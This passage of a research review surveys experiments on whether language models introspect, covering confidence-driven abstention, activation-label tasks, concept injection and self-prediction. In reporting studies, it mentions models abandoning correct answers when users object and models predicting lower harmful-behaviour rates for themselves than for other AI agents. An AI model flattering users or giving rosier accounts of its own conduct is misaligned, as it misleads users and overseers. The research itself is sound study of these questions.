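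Models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain in the baseline test. This is odd, because a model should find it easiest to anticipate an answer it is sure of. The words "your answer was incorrect" may lower the probability of whichever option the model favours, which would change the answer only when the second choice is almost as probable. This would also explain why the second choice so often replaced the first.

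Success here would show that a model can use information about what it would answer, but it wouldn't require a separate monitoring process. The model in the earlier example, which contains only $x$, could succeed by answering no whenever $x$ is positive and yes whenever it is negative.

### Confidence and abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured models' confidence before they had any option to abstain. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 1,000 four-option SimpleQA questions. The researchers took the probability each model gave its chosen option and rescaled it using 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels.

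The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its probability-based confidence from the first round predicted these decisions much better than anything else the researchers tried, including the question's difficulty (GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the options shuffled), its wording and how easily relevant text could be retrieved. The fitted rule for a question of average difficulty was roughly

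$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(C-0.77)/0.20}},$$

where $C$ is the confidence from the first round. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at 77% confidence. It abstained about 79% of the time at 50% confidence, and still about 34% of the time at 90%.

With such a gradual rule, abstaining helped GPT-4o less than it could have. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those it chose to answer. The same confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.90 on the questions used for rescaling. At that AUROC, a model that kept only its most confident 43.4% of answers would have got about 94% of them right, assuming the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two equally wide bell curves.

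Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after controlling for probability-based confidence, and vice versa. This is useful evidence because the ratings predicted what the models did later, in a prompt that asked for no rating. The ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so they reflected something that influenced abstention but was not a better guide to correctness.

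Kumaran and colleagues suggest that stated confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation, though they accept that their results don't establish a second-order process. Two measures can each improve a prediction even if both are noisy readings of one signal. For example, two imprecise thermometers together predict whether someone will put on a coat better than either does alone, even though both measure the same temperature.

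Gemma's activations just before the answer give some reason to think there is more than one signal. Probes on these activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in probability-based confidence. If a single signal explained both results, the two measures should correlate at about √(0.39 × 0.58), or 0.48. Their correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4 across the four models. But Gemma had already read all four options by this point, so both signals could have come from comparing them.

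The researchers also altered Gemma's activations with a steering pattern. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. They built the pattern by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it only slightly preferred one. The pattern may therefore reflect a preference for abstaining as well as confidence.

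In a final test, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o's decisions depended on both the threshold and its earlier confidence, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly ever abstained until the researchers reworded the instruction, so a model's failure to act on its confidence may depend on the wording of the prompt.

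### What an outsider could infer

None of these experiments fully rules out that an outsider could have made the same decisions. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining privileged access to a quantity by two conditions: an observer who has only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover the quantity, and the model can, because its internal states encode it.

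Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. Siyuan Song and colleagues found that the model's report followed the style of the sentence. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, and when asked for a "factual" one, a low temperature, whatever the real setting. Another model given the same text could infer the temperature just as well.

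Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A language model uses its internal states in every computation, including when it decides whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They argue that introspection also requires a second-order state, which represents something about another state of the model. An accurate report can't establish that the model has such a state, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large could be very reliable without any self-monitoring.

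### Labels from the model's own activations

Ji-An and colleagues, who consider stated confidence too indirect, designed a task in which a model has to report something about its activations. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a measurement of their own brain activity. The task has four steps:

1. The model reads short descriptions of good and bad behaviour, and the researchers average its activations over the tokens of each sentence.
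2. They choose a direction in the space of activations and measure how far each average lies along it.
3. They turn this measurement into a label, 0 or 1.
4. They show the model a series of sentences with their labels and ask for the label of a new sentence.

The prompt contains no explanation of the labels. One direction best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, second most and so on, and most of these had no obvious meaning.

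Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate with more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest, and it did better on the principal components that accounted for more of the variation. It remained much less accurate on all of them than an ideal observer with direct access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

The difficulty is that the sentence largely determines the activations. Suppose "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" gets label 1, and the same sentence with "hated" instead of "loved" gets label 0. Anyone could learn to give label 1 to kind behaviour without knowing that the labels came from a neural network. Singh and colleagues tested this objection in two ways.

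For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral labels before using them to find a direction. The resulting direction was still a real feature of the activations, but it was arbitrary and no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. This result is weaker evidence against Ji-An and colleagues' claim than it seems, because they claim only that models can report some directions, and an arbitrary one may account for very little of the variation.

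In the other test, whose result is harder to rebut, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each word before the network has processed it in context. Given as many examples as the model had, these classifiers predicted the labels from the first principal component at least as well as the model did. The model could therefore have learned the labels from the words alone, so its success isn't evidence that it used its activations in any special way.

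### Changing the activations but not the text

One way to answer the objection is to alter the model's activations while keeping the text the same. A report that depends only on the text should not change. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions that contain a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York.

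They first measured how strongly each of the two answers, Paris and New York, featured in the model's activations while it reasoned. They copied individual activations into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe them, and counted how often the description mentioned each city. They used this count to label every question low, middle or high for each answer. As in the task by Ji-An's group, they then gave the model labelled examples, 30 in this case, and had it predict the labels of new questions.

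Singh and colleagues again tried to predict the labels without the model. Their classifiers received only two names from each prompt, such as "France" and "New York". Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
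| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The table shows that much of the necessary information is in the names. It doesn't show that the models could have learned the same rule from 30 examples, because the classifiers were trained on 450 questions.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then inserted an activation that encoded the false answer while the model read the question. Gemma labeled the false answer "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%, and the true answer "high" 23% of the time, down from 35%. Llama's labels moved in the same directions. Inserting an activation for an unrelated name moved the labels by 0.09 of a step on average, compared with 0.52 for the activation that encoded the false answer.

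These reports clearly depended on the models' internal states and not just on the text. But the inserted activation may have worked much like an extra mention of New York. If a model predicts labels from the names in the question, strengthening its representation of one name will change the prediction even if the model does not monitor its own states. Singh and colleagues make this point, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary computation could explain the result.

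The two models also predicted their own labels better than each other's across 356 cases in which one answer clearly dominated in Gemma but not in Llama. Because every case differed in this direction, a general tendency to choose certain labels could explain some of the advantage.

In a related experiment, Jack Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked what it detected. Claude models sometimes noticed an injected concept and rarely reported one when there was none. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, then added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported this as an injection. Even when the models could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, they failed to tell injections from manipulated prompts.

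These models may have detected only that something was unusual. Still, a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them, so confusing the two causes doesn't rule out self-monitoring. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a more specific task, in which the model has to report whether researchers altered its activations and, if so, at which position in the text. The text itself stays the same.

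A state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model with an injected "pain" state that changed its behaviour and remained detectable in its activations where it formed its answer. The model could be trained to name the state without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, however it was asked, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

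Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's group trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between flats or refrigerators. Each person gave random weights to five features, and the training examples never stated those weights. When the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave each feature, the answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind the models' choices. Versions without this training did no better than guessing, so common sense about what people prefer can't explain the result. But the models might have learned the weights during training as facts about their own preferences, then recalled them without monitoring any decision.

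### Do self-descriptions fit other models equally well?

*Strangers to Themselves* tests self-knowledge by checking whose behaviour a model's description of itself fits. One of its nine sets of behavioural tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, in each school or university subject. The model predicts its rate for every subject, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Another set, the capability test, is the closest to confidence because it concerns which subjects a model does well in.

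| Source of the prediction | All nine tests | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

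Seeing the questions made predictions more accurate, but asking the model about itself rather than about AI agents in general made little difference. The averages in the last two rows have an advantage because combining several models cancels some of their individual errors. In a fairer comparison, which takes one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

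The capability result is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. The study estimates how much of the reliable variation is specific to one model as

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For capability, this share was only about 0.04, so a model had almost nothing distinctive to know about itself. On some tests of how models act as agents it reached about 0.97, and self-predictions were poor there too.

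Naming the model changed the level of its predictions. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest models did not describe themselves significantly more accurately than smaller ones.

### The same comparison for confidence

To run this comparison on confidence, two models, A and B, would state their confidence in the same set of answers, without being told who wrote them. Half the answers would come from A and half from B. If a model has privileged access, its confidence should separate right from wrong answers especially well among its own. Writing $\text{AUROC}_{A\to B}$ for how well A's confidence does this among B's answers, the average advantage is

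$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\text{AUROC}_{A\to A}-\text{AUROC}_{B\to A})+(\text{AUROC}_{B\to B}-\text{AUROC}_{A\to B})\bigr].$$

When one model is the better judge, comparing in only one direction can make the other seem to lack self-knowledge. Suppose A scores 0.70 on its own answers and 0.68 on B's, while B scores 0.75 on A's answers and 0.77 on its own. B judges A's answers better than A does, but averaged over both sets of answers, the model that wrote them still has an advantage of 0.02. Both models need to rate the same answers, because confidence in one answer isn't comparable to confidence in a different one. If A is sure of "Canberra" and B has answered "Sydney", A's high confidence predicts that B is wrong.

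Researchers have run versions of this test, mostly with trained predictors or probes. Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for one of their two models, while *Generalized Correctness Models* found none. In the second study, a general predictor trained on past results from several models predicted the successes of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions better than all the alternatives tested, with an ECE of at most 0.02. A record of models' past results can evidently replace much of what a model might know about itself.

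The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found for a model's own activations on factual questions was absent in the early layers and became reliable from around layers 10 to 15. This would make sense if the advantage came from the model retrieving a fact it has learned. When they added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, to the outside observers, the three smaller models kept an average advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on factual questions, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. Much of the information the probes used was simpler, since they kept a good part of their accuracy on factual questions when the researchers kept only names and nouns.

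Kim and Kang came closer to the proposed test. They used stated confidence and did not tell the models who had written each answer. The models were more confident in their own wrong answers than in another model's, so having produced an answer made them worse at judging it, at least for those errors.
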